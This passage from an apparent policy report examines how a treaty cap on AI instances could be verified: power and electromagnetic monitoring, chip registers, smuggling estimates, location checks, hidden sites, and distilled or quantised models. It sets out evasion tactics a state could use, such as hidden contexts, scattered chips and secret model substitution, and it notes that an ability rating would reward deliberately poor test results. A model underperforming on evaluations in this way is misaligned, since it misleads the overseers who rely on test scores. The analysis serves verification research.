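Extra inference also lacks the features that expose training. A hidden training run adds a backward pass and an optimiser update, whereas an extra context usually joins an existing batch and adds a little to calculations the chip is already doing. Legitimate traffic varies during the day, so a signature check that accepts the busiest hour may also accept hidden contexts during a quiet one. An operator could make this worse by running 500 contexts while inspectors record the signal from what they believe are 100.

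Hidden contexts might be easier to notice if they ran in a separate batch than if they were added to the declared one. If re-runs at the declared batch size forced a prover to separate them, the chip would have to alternate between the two batches. Kimpson's monitor detected training that alternated with inference, but nobody has tested it on two alternating inference jobs.

Electromagnetic signals could provide more detail than power measurements. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) reports picking up signals from a consumer GPU 100 centimetres away, through glass. The signals showed individual decoding steps, and larger batches took longer per step, though not in proportion to their size. On a large system, step length would be a weak guide to the number of contexts, because a batch of 100 takes only slightly longer per step than a single context.

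Counting the steps may be more useful, since the verifier could divide tokens by steps to get the number of active contexts. A probe could count the steps without relying on the prover's software, but the verifier would still need a trustworthy token count from another source.

Such a probe could also reveal secrets. Horvath and colleagues developed their method to steal model weights, and *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes using a device's electromagnetic emissions to recover the text a model generates. A prover would therefore have good reason to insist that the raw signal go only to a trusted cluster, which would pass on the number of steps and delete the rest.

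## Undeclared facilities and untracked chips

Meters and attestation cover only the chips that a verifier knows about, so even perfect readings from every declared data centre would not reveal chips that the prover did not disclose. Better checks at declared sites may also lead the prover to move instances to undeclared ones.

Most plans for finding hidden chips assume that the owner wants to train a large model, which takes thousands of chips working closely together. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and they can be almost anywhere.

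### Why inference is easy to scatter

Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging results, in large clusters about once a second. If a model has a trillion weights and the exchange uses two bytes for each, the chips share 2 terabytes every time. Separate instances don't need to exchange anything with one another, and they send their users only text. The server in the earlier example has eight H200s and room for 125 instances. If every instance wrote 35 tokens per second, at about 4 bytes per token, the server would send out only 0.14 megabits per second and would take more than three years to send 2 terabytes.

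*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using this difference to prevent secret training. Inspectors would divide chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and a slow connection to the outside. A group could still answer users but could not efficiently join a large training run. This would help enforce a limit on training but not a cap on instances, since 128 H200s can hold 2,000 instances without a link to any other group.

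Suppose, for illustration, that a prover hides 10,000 H200s. At 125 instances per eight chips, they could hold about 156,000 instances. The same source estimates that a data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip. If H200s need about the same, the prover could arrange the hidden chips like this:

| Arrangement of 10,000 chips | Power per site | Instances per site |
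|---|---|---|
| One site | 12 megawatts | 156,000 |
| 10 sites of 1,000 chips | 1.2 megawatts | 15,600 |
| 78 sites of 128 chips | 150 kilowatts | 2,000 |
| 1,250 sites of eight chips | 10 kilowatts | 125 |

A site in the last row would use about as much electricity as nine American homes. AA-AgentPerf found 1.4 agents per H200 with a larger model and a speed target. At that rate, the 10,000 chips would run only 14,000 agents.

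The prover has to deliver a model's weights to each site only once, and Kimi K2.6's 500 GB would fit on a portable drive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests keeping a model's weights inside a few closely monitored data centres, and warns that this may be the only way to monitor all of the model's inference. Security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing the weights could take many years to build, and it would also have to satisfy the other side that insiders weren't taking copies out. It would come too late for open models like Kimi K2.6, or for weights that a prover copied before the treaty.

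### Counting chips from the factory onwards

If a verifier can't count on finding every building, it can try to account for every chip. Fewer than 20 factories are needed to make the world's AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which recommends tracking chips over searching for data centres. Inspectors would record each chip when it left the factory, or find it at its present site, and then use cameras or security features on the chip to make sure it stayed under observation. The verifier could then calculate:

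Missing chips = chips made − chips found at declared sites − chips confirmed destroyed

A complete chip register would reveal even one missing chip, so it would work however small the undeclared site was, although it wouldn't show where the chip had gone. But a small percentage error in the register could amount to many chips. Companies had sold 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s by the end of 2025. An error of 1% in that figure would be 34,000 chips, enough to run nearly 2 million agents at the 57.5 agents per chip in NVIDIA's test.

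No register of this kind exists, though researchers have proposed parts of one. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that exporters notify the US government whenever a controlled AI chip is exported, re-exported or transferred to a new owner. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the American policy institute IAPS, proposes combining a central chip register with remote checks of where each chip is.

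Recording who buys chips from a factory isn't enough to track them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The factory was well known, but its order book would have listed the wrong customers. A state with its own factories could also leave some of their output off the register, so the verifier would need inspectors inside those factories to count the chips.

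Chip smuggling gives some idea of how much hardware can escape existing controls. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Those chips would have as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026.

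In the interview, the CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise explains that such estimates start from the more than ten smuggling schemes that indictments and journalists have exposed, which together set a minimum. Researchers then use statistical models to estimate undetected smuggling, and that part is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled or missing H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its estimate of the true total is 660,000, about a third of China's total AI computing power, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. These figures can't be compared directly with the 450,000, because one newer chip can count as several H100-equivalents.

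Converting chips to instances shows what the uncertainty would mean for a cap. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, enough for the weights of Kimi K2.6 and 28 caches of 5 GB, one per instance. If all the smuggled chips were H100s, Epoch AI's interval would run from about 1 million to 5.6 million instances.

A treaty might do better than export controls, because the receiving state would be a party to it and could declare the chips itself. Feldgoise also points out that chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, any of whom can divert them, and a register could follow them through each sale. But an American verifier would have no records of its own to check a Chinese declaration of smuggled chips against. If China declared 660,000 H100-equivalents, the verifier couldn't tell whether another 500,000 were missing from the list.

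### Checking where a chip is

Once a chip is on the register, the verifier needs to know that it hasn't moved. It can do this remotely by measuring how long a signal takes to reach the chip and come back. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends a message. The chip signs a reply with its secret key, which shows that the right chip has answered. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

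Greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in an optical fibre, so a chip that replies over fibre within 4 milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres away. A slow network makes the chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look closer as long as the key is still inside the chip. With several landmark servers, the verifier can narrow down where the chip must be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated the method with H100s.

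CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, examines whether location checks could help enforce US export controls. It compares physical inspections, video inspections, inspections of chips sent in by mail, inventory software, and ways for a chip to report its position. The last group includes satellite navigation, inferring location from the networks a chip connects to, and the signal timing described above. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria.

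The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, covering a very wide range of assumptions, to compare what the two methods would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario, though this result comes from a model, not a field trial. Tavenner reports that the researchers still want inspectors to follow up on what signal timing finds. IAPS had earlier estimated that a purely software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

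The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so it can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. A circle with that radius covers roughly 3,300 square kilometres, enough for a large city and its suburbs. This may not matter for export controls, where the main question is whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. But a cap on instances applies to chips that a state may lawfully own, and the verifier needs to know whether they are in a declared building. A prover could move 1,000 chips from a declared hall to a hidden one across town, and their replies would still arrive on time.

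Signal timing also works only on chips that respond. If a registered chip stops responding, the verifier has a reason to investigate, although the chip may just be broken or disconnected. The verifier gets no such warning about a chip that was never registered.

Some controlled chips can't take part because they lack the secure area that holds the key. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical commentary on CSET's study, compares the options for the rest. Signing in ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure. Hardware signing is the most secure but can't be added to chips already in use, and CSET recommended firmware as a compromise. The commentary objects that a network connection to the secure area would expose whatever the chip is protecting, and that attackers could overload the 39 to 500 landmark servers or interfere with the delays.

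The objection to a network connection is serious for counting instances, because a flaw in the secure area could undermine attested counts as well as locations. The objection is weaker if the server passes the signed reply along, as in ordinary attestation, because the secure area then needs no connection of its own. Interfering with the delays would mostly cause false alarms, since it can only make chips look further away.

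Extracted keys are a greater danger, since another machine at the declared site could use a chip's key to answer for it while the chip ran elsewhere. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware rather than by a key. Their prototype recognised individual GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. An inspectorate would need to know whether the method still works among 100,000 chips of the same type.

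### NVIDIA's location requirement

The largest trial of remote location checks is now commercial. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the software verifies the identity and location of NVIDIA's products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. The software uses server data and signal delays to do this, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

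NVIDIA says the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, equal to about 3% of the number of GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025. Voltgrid News notes that the company gave no start date or list of chips and didn't explain what would happen to a cloud company that refused. The software relies on signed reports that work only on Blackwell chips, such as the GB200 and GB300, and the newer Vera Rubin chips. This excludes the many H100s and H200s still in use.

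The data would also go to one company and one government, so a treaty would have to give the other side access to the landmark servers and the replies.

### Chips rented in a third country

A rented chip can pass every location check while running instances for a company in another country. Chinese companies could legally rent advanced NVIDIA chips this way when they could not import them. In November 2026, the United States restricted this practice with an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

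*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 16 November and that took effect on 19 November. A data centre abroad now needs an American licence if it supplies more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027.

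The points measure a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has about 15,800 points, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers of eight. At 28 instances per server, a data centre could host about 2,700 instances for Chinese companies without a licence. H200s have the same number of points but more memory, so 95 H200 servers could host about 11,900. A limit on speed is therefore a poor substitute for a limit on instances. If the threshold applies to each data centre separately, as Faisal's description suggests, a customer could also rent chips at several data centres and stay below it at each.

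NVIDIA has added its own conditions. According to Faisal, neoclouds must now give the company a list of their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates them any chips. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that foreign cloud companies must also get at least 51% of their revenue from outside China. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) adds that NVIDIA plans to apply the remote-access rule to servers worldwide.

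Customer lists are closer to what a treaty would need than location data, because they link chips to the people using them. A verifier could compare each list with what the customers' own states had declared. However, a customer may be a front for someone else, as in the allegation about Huawei, and even an accurate list shows only how much computing capacity each customer rents, not how many AI instances the customer runs.

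### Looking for the building

Unregistered chips still need a building, electricity and cooling, all of which can reveal them. Satellite images can show a new hall, rows of cooling units on its roof and the power lines leading to it. This should work well for a site that draws hundreds of megawatts, because it could be mistaken for little other than heavy industry.

At 6 megawatts, the signs are much weaker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips each, even if it needed many of them. It cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres in the world with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, any of which could house such a cluster among ordinary servers. Liquid cooling might distinguish an AI hall, but some powerful chips are air-cooled, and a state could probably disguise the difference. A state could also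 draw power from outside the public grid, for example from naval reactors. The United States alone has at least 100 of these, each producing tens of megawatts of electricity or more.

Thermal images have a similar limit. The heat sensors on the American Landsat satellites have a resolution of about 100 metres. If a 12-megawatt site released all its heat evenly over a square 100 metres on each side, it would give off 1,200 watts per square metre, slightly more than the midday sun delivers. A site with 128 chips would give off only 15. These are simple upper estimates, since wind and water carry much of the heat away. They suggest that thermal images could help find sites of several megawatts but not a few racks in an office block. Sharper sensors would help only if someone already knew where to point them.

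Grid records could reveal sites of a similar size, but all 10,000 chips could share one building without reaching the 50-megawatt threshold of the American register of large loads. The proposed national survey would include the 1,000-chip sites, but it relies on the operator to report them. Electricity use will also become a weaker clue. The computation chips deliver per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so after three years, work that took 12 megawatts would take about 3.

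*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled a dataset of over 500 systems from public sources. By comparing their total performance with estimates of chip production and sales, it concluded that the dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Most owners of the missing systems had probably just not published the details, rather than tried to hide them. An intelligence agency with satellites and informants would find more, but it would also be looking for sites that someone had deliberately hidden.

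Purchase records can lead investigators to chips without any sign of a building. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company registers to trace restricted NVIDIA chips that had probably reached China. The routes included purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and a $4.6 billion importer already under American scrutiny. The method can find quite small buyers because it doesn't rely on detecting electricity use or heat. However, it works only if somebody leaves a record, and a government hiding its own purchases could stop publishing the records. The records also show who bought a chip more reliably than where it is running.

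### Consumer hardware

A register of AI chips would probably leave out gaming GPUs and laptops, which together contain a great deal of computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies the main risk as someone pooling them for a training run, as people have pooled computers to mine cryptocurrency. It predicts that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice an effort on that scale.

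Inference is different because a machine with enough memory to hold a whole model can run it alone. A high-end gaming GPU has only about 32 GB, so it would take 16 of them just to hold the weights of Kimi K2.6, and they would have to exchange data for every token over fairly slow links. Large models are therefore likely to stay on AI accelerators for now. Small models already run on laptops, and it's hard to see how a treaty could count these instances without intruding on millions of private homes. Setting a minimum model size or speed in the treaty's definition would exclude most of them, but the minimum would have to be updated as small models become more capable.

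### One large site or many small ones

One reason for optimism is that instances are valuable mainly in large numbers. A state that wanted 10 million hidden instances on H200 servers would have to divert 640,000 chips, a noticeable share of the world's chip production, and find nearly 800 megawatts to run them at 1.2 kilowatts each. A register with an error of a few per cent might miss the chips, but satellite images, utilities or one of the many people involved would probably reveal the project.

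Dividing the hardware also creates more sites to find. The chances of discovery accumulate across sites, as they do across samples when a verifier checks logs. If each of 78 sites had an independent 1% chance of discovery, the verifier would have a 54% chance of finding at least one. At 5% each, the chance would be 98%. A prover who scattered the chips to avoid detection by satellite could therefore be more likely to get caught than one who put them in a single well-hidden building.

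The argument for scattering is even stronger for instances than for training. Inspectors who find one of 78 sites used in a training run can disrupt the run and follow its network links to the others. But if the sites serve separate instances, finding one exposes only 2,000 of 156,000 instances, and the rest can keep running. Finding a very small site might not even prove a violation, because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires registration only above 16 H100-equivalents. An owner could lawfully have an unregistered server with eight H100s.

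How much undeclared chips matter depends on the size of the quota. Suppose a verifier is confident that it would notice 10,000 missing H200s, but not a smaller number. The prover could then run up to about 156,000 undetected instances. That is less than 2% of a quota of 10 million, but if the quota were 100,000, the prover could comply fully at its declared data centres and still run more than twice the permitted number.

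## Distilled and compressed models

An actor can declare all its chips truthfully and still run more instances by switching to a model that needs less memory, arithmetic or energy. Developers already build such models to cut costs, mainly by distillation, quantisation and sparse activation.

### How developers make models cheaper to run

In distillation, a large model (the teacher) answers a great many prompts, and the developer trains a smaller model (the student) to give similar answers. A developer who owns the teacher can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. If the teacher gives "doctor" 60% and "nurse" 30%, the student learns that "nurse" was a reasonable answer too, which the written text alone would not show. Either way, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce:

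Distillation error = average difference between teacher's output and student's output

A developer can distil someone else's model using only its written answers. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the American policy organisation SCSP, is about this practice.

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. A common method divides the weights into blocks, chooses a scale for each block, and rounds each weight to the nearest whole multiple of that scale. With 4 bits, the multiplier can take only 16 values, such as the integers from −8 to 7. If the scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.537 becomes 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

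A trillion weights take up 2,000 GB at 16 bits each, 1,000 GB at 8 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits. The eight-chip server from the earlier example has 1,128 GB, so it can't hold the 16-bit version. It can hold the 8-bit version with 25 caches of 5 GB, or the 4-bit version with 125. Going from 8 bits to 4 lets the server run five times as many instances.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. This sparse activation saves arithmetic, because a model needs about two operations per token for every weight it uses. A model with a trillion weights needs about 2 trillion operations per token if it uses all of them, but about 60 billion if it uses only 30 billion. All the experts must still stay in memory, because the router may choose any of them for the next token. Karvonen and colleagues point out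 that the choice of experts can also depend on what else is in the batch, which is another reason re-runs may not match.

| Technique | Memory for weights | Cache per instance | Arithmetic and energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Shrinks with the model | Usually shrinks | Shrink with the model |
| Quantisation | Halves when the bits halve | Shrinks only if the operator quantises the cache too | Shrink on chips with fast low-precision arithmetic |
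| Sparse activation | No saving | No saving | Shrink with the share of weights in use |

### The same server with a smaller model

Suppose the operator of the eight-chip server replaces the large model with a distilled student that has 40 billion weights, stored in 4 bits each. The student takes up 20 GB, so each chip can hold its own copy. If each instance needs 1 GB of cache, the calculation for one chip is:

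(141 GB − 20 GB) ÷ 1 GB = 121 instances

The whole server can hold 968 instances instead of 125. Most of the gain comes from the smaller cache, since the server would hold 192 instances of the student with 5 GB caches and 628 of the large model with 1 GB caches. Each of the 968 instances also runs about as fast as each of the 125 did, because a full chip still has to reread 141 GB for each token.

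Limits on chips, power or chip-hours would all allow the same increase, here assuming 1.2 kilowatts per chip:

| Limit | Instances of the large model | Instances of the student |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 156,000 | 1.2 million |
| 1 megawatt | 13,000 | 101,000 |
| 1 million chip-hours a week | 93,000 | 720,000 |

The prover could fill in every line of its declaration truthfully and still run almost eight times as many instances.

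A direct cap on instances would still apply to the student, but a chip count could no longer rule out a violation so easily. Under a quota of 200,000 instances, 10,000 chips running the large model could not exceed the limit, but the same chips could hold 1.2 million instances of the student.

### How quickly the conversion changes

The cost of a given level of AI performance falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to a September 2026 Epoch AI study summarised in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI worked out the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions at an average of 30 cents per question. Within 18 months, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well at about 1/725 of the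 cost, a much faster fall than the 47-fold drop the average trend would give over that period.

The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest when models first reach it, by 66% per quarter, compared with 32% per quarter two years later. The conversion rates in a treaty mainly about the most capable models would therefore go out of date especially quickly.

A 13-fold fall in price doesn't mean that a chip can run 13 times as many instances, because prices also reflect competition and the cost of hardware. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money, so part of the fall may be subsidy. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell more slowly, by 5 to 10 times a year. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, quotes their estimate of about threefold a year for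 algorithms alone, which they reached by looking only at open models, to control for competition, and allowing for cheaper hardware. Threefold is probably the better guide for a cap on chips. At that rate, a chip that could run 100 instances at a given level of ability could run roughly 300 a year later.

New hardware can also increase output per megawatt. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that NVIDIA measured up to 30 times as much output per megawatt from its Vera Rubin system as from its GB300 system on agents' work. This is the manufacturer's best-case figure, but a limit in megawatts that seemed strict for one generation of chips could still be very loose for the next.

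The choice of model already affects how many agents a set of chips can run more than a year of progress does. Epoch AI's estimate of 33 to 171 million agents on the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 rises to 1.9 billion if every agent uses the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Stewart reports that the same chips could run only 30 to 60 million agents with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Li and Bye calculate that 1.9 billion agents running nonstop would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, so the chips could run even more agents with a small distilled model.

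### What a distilled model loses

A distilled model (the student) may learn only some of what its teacher model can do. A treaty could count an instance of the student the same as an instance of the teacher if the two were equally capable.

How much a student model gains from its teacher varies by task. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) tested small models on 15 reasoning tasks before and after they learned from a teacher's written reasoning. Distillation usually helped, but it had little or no benefit, or did harm, on four tasks when the paper compared small and large teachers, and on five when it compared teachers with short and long reasoning. Several of these tasks involved formal logic.

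Wang (2026) argues in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that distillation preserves only what the developer measures, so a distilled model that matches its teacher's score may still have lost other abilities, such as recovering from a mistake or recognising when not to answer. Wang cites tests of distilled programming models that found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62%, which ordinary accuracy tests had missed.

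Distillation also changes some behavior that has little to do with ability. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled reasoning models had a stereotype rate of 10.5% on harmless prompts, compared with 4.9% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. But in one kind of attack, they leaked private information in 50% of cases, compared with 97% for the ordinary models. A less capable copy may therefore be more or less harmful than the original.

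Running more copies can make up for some of the lost quality, but not all of it. In *Interaction Scaling*, Li and Shi (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4, a frontier model, 15 hard programming tasks. When the model made many separate attempts at each task and a perfect judge picked the best, its success rate levelled off at 86.7%. The rate reached 100% when the model could see which tests its program had failed and revise the program. The experiment didn't involve a distilled model, but it suggests that thousands of copies may all miss the same answer unless something outside the model can show them what is wrong. A July 2026 report from Epoch AI describes a related limit for automated research, where progress may depend on how well millions of virtual researchers can divide their work and recombine it.

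Distillation can also reduce the number of instances a job needs. *AgentArk* (2026) describes training a single agent to reproduce the reasoning of a group of agents working together. To the extent that this succeeds, an actor could replace the group with one instance and report a lower count while doing the same work.

### Secret substitution

A prover could declare the large model and secretly serve the student. If it declares 125 instances of the large model on the eight-chip server, it could fit 125 instances of the student on two chips and use the other six for 726 undeclared instances.

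Output checks have a good chance of catching this. The Token-DiFR method can detect a 4-bit copy of the declared model within 300 tokens, and a separately trained student would normally differ from its teacher by much more. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a systematic change affects outputs everywhere, so the verifier can find it by checking a random sample. Wang's review cites evidence that students can improve through distillation while still failing to match their teachers' probabilities. So even a student that satisfies users would tend to choose different tokens from its teacher when the verifier re-ran the work with the same seed.

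A small model in a server's memory would not prove substitution, because operators who use speculative decoding legitimately keep a small draft model there. Output checks could reveal that the 125 declared instances run a false model, but they could not reveal the 726 instances missing from the log.

### Models below the treaty's definition

Checking outputs wouldn't help if the treaty didn't count the student at all. A treaty needs some lower limit on which models it counts, or it would cover spam filters and the small models on people's laptops. But wherever the limit is, an actor can run as many instances of a model just below it as its chips allow. If the illustrative student fell below the limit, an actor could run 1.2 million instances of it on 10,000 chips and still have an official count of zero.

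The choice of measure determines which models escape:

| The treaty counts models with at least | Example of an exempt model |
|---|---|
| 50 billion weights | The student, with 40 billion |
| 50 billion weights in use per token | A sparse model with a trillion weights that uses 30 billion at a time |
| 100 GB of weights | A model with 150 billion weights at 4 bits each, which takes up 75 GB |
| A given amount of training computation | A student, if the treaty ignores the computation that went into its teacher |

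Using several measures at once would close some of these gaps. A treaty could also add the teacher's training computation to the student's, but the verifier would then have to determine which teacher the student learned from. That could be difficult if the developer trained the student on text from several models.

Lowering the threshold to cover every capable student model would give inspectors a long and incomplete list of models to look for, which would eventually include models that run on consumer hardware. Epoch AI projects how many notable models will exceed various thresholds of training computation, but warns that the number of published models above a low threshold, such as 10²³ FLOP, could easily be four times its projection. Unpublished models would add to that number.

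### Counting by ability

A treaty could give each model a rating and count a weaker instance as less than one:

Adjusted count = sum over all models of (instances × ability rating)

Whether an actor has broken the treaty could depend on how many tries examiners give a student model at each task. Suppose the quota is 700,000, and an actor runs 100,000 instances of a frontier model rated 1 and a million instances of a student. If examiners allowed one try and rated the student 0.5, the adjusted count would be 600,000, which is under the quota. If they allowed two tries and the rating rose to 0.7, the count would be 800,000, which is over it.

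General indexes have a similar problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147.1 (90% interval 145.3 to 148.5) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, so it isn't certain which model is better. The scores also don't show how many instances of one model could do the work of one instance of the other.

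Ratings would also depend on which skill the examiners measured. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models in December 2026. In cybersecurity, the best open model was 6 to 7 months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Open models aren't necessarily distilled, but a single rating would likewise hide how the gap between a student and its teacher varies by skill. The examiners would also need to replace the tests regularly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that using one set for all models is a mistake.

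An average rating may also give too little weight to a dangerous skill. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, an open model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. An actor running many instances of such a model could do a lot of damage even if the model's average rating were low.

The most serious weakness is that the prover would benefit from a low rating. Developers normally want their models to do well on tests, but this rule would give them a reason to train a model to do badly, or to improve it after the test. Better tools can also raise a model's performance without changing its weights, as the programming experiment showed. Governments have some experience of testing models together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers one joint British and American test, which included a benchmark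 for turning known software flaws into working attacks. But a published model like Kimi K3 is easier to test than one whose owner wants it to do badly.

### Revising the rates or capping computation

If a treaty converted its quota into a number of chips, the parties could revise the conversion rate as models improved, but annual revisions would probably be too infrequent. If algorithms improved threefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, the rate would be about 30% out of date after three months. If capacity followed Epoch AI's price trend, the rate would be off by almost a factor of two over the same period.

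Frequent revisions would be hard on actors that still used large models. At 125 instances per eight chips, a quota of one million instances allows 64,000 H200s. If the treaty adopted the student as its reference model, the allowance would fall to about 8,300. An honest state that still ran the large model would have to turn off most of its chips and could then run only about 129,000 instances. The treaty could use a separate rate for each declared model, but the verifier would then have to confirm which model was on every chip. States would also have a reason to dispute every revision, because each one would change how much hardware they could use.

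The simplest alternative is to cap inference compute instead of counting instances. Nobody would need to decide where one instance ends and another begins, or which models are too small to count. Meters, chip registers and compute accounting are better suited to checking such a cap than to counting contexts. The verifier would still have to separate inference from training, unless the cap covered both.

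A fixed cap on computation would allow more instances every year as algorithms improve. If algorithms continued to improve threefold a year, the cap would have to fall by about two thirds a year to keep the number of instances at a given level of ability constant. A limit on chips or megawatts would have to fall faster, because each new generation of hardware does more computation per chip and per megawatt.

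A cap on computation could limit a rival state's AI workforce reasonably well, because a weaker model usually needs less computation but also does less valuable work. It would do little to limit how many AI systems could claim votes or welfare payments, because an actor could run far more of them on the same computation by using smaller models.
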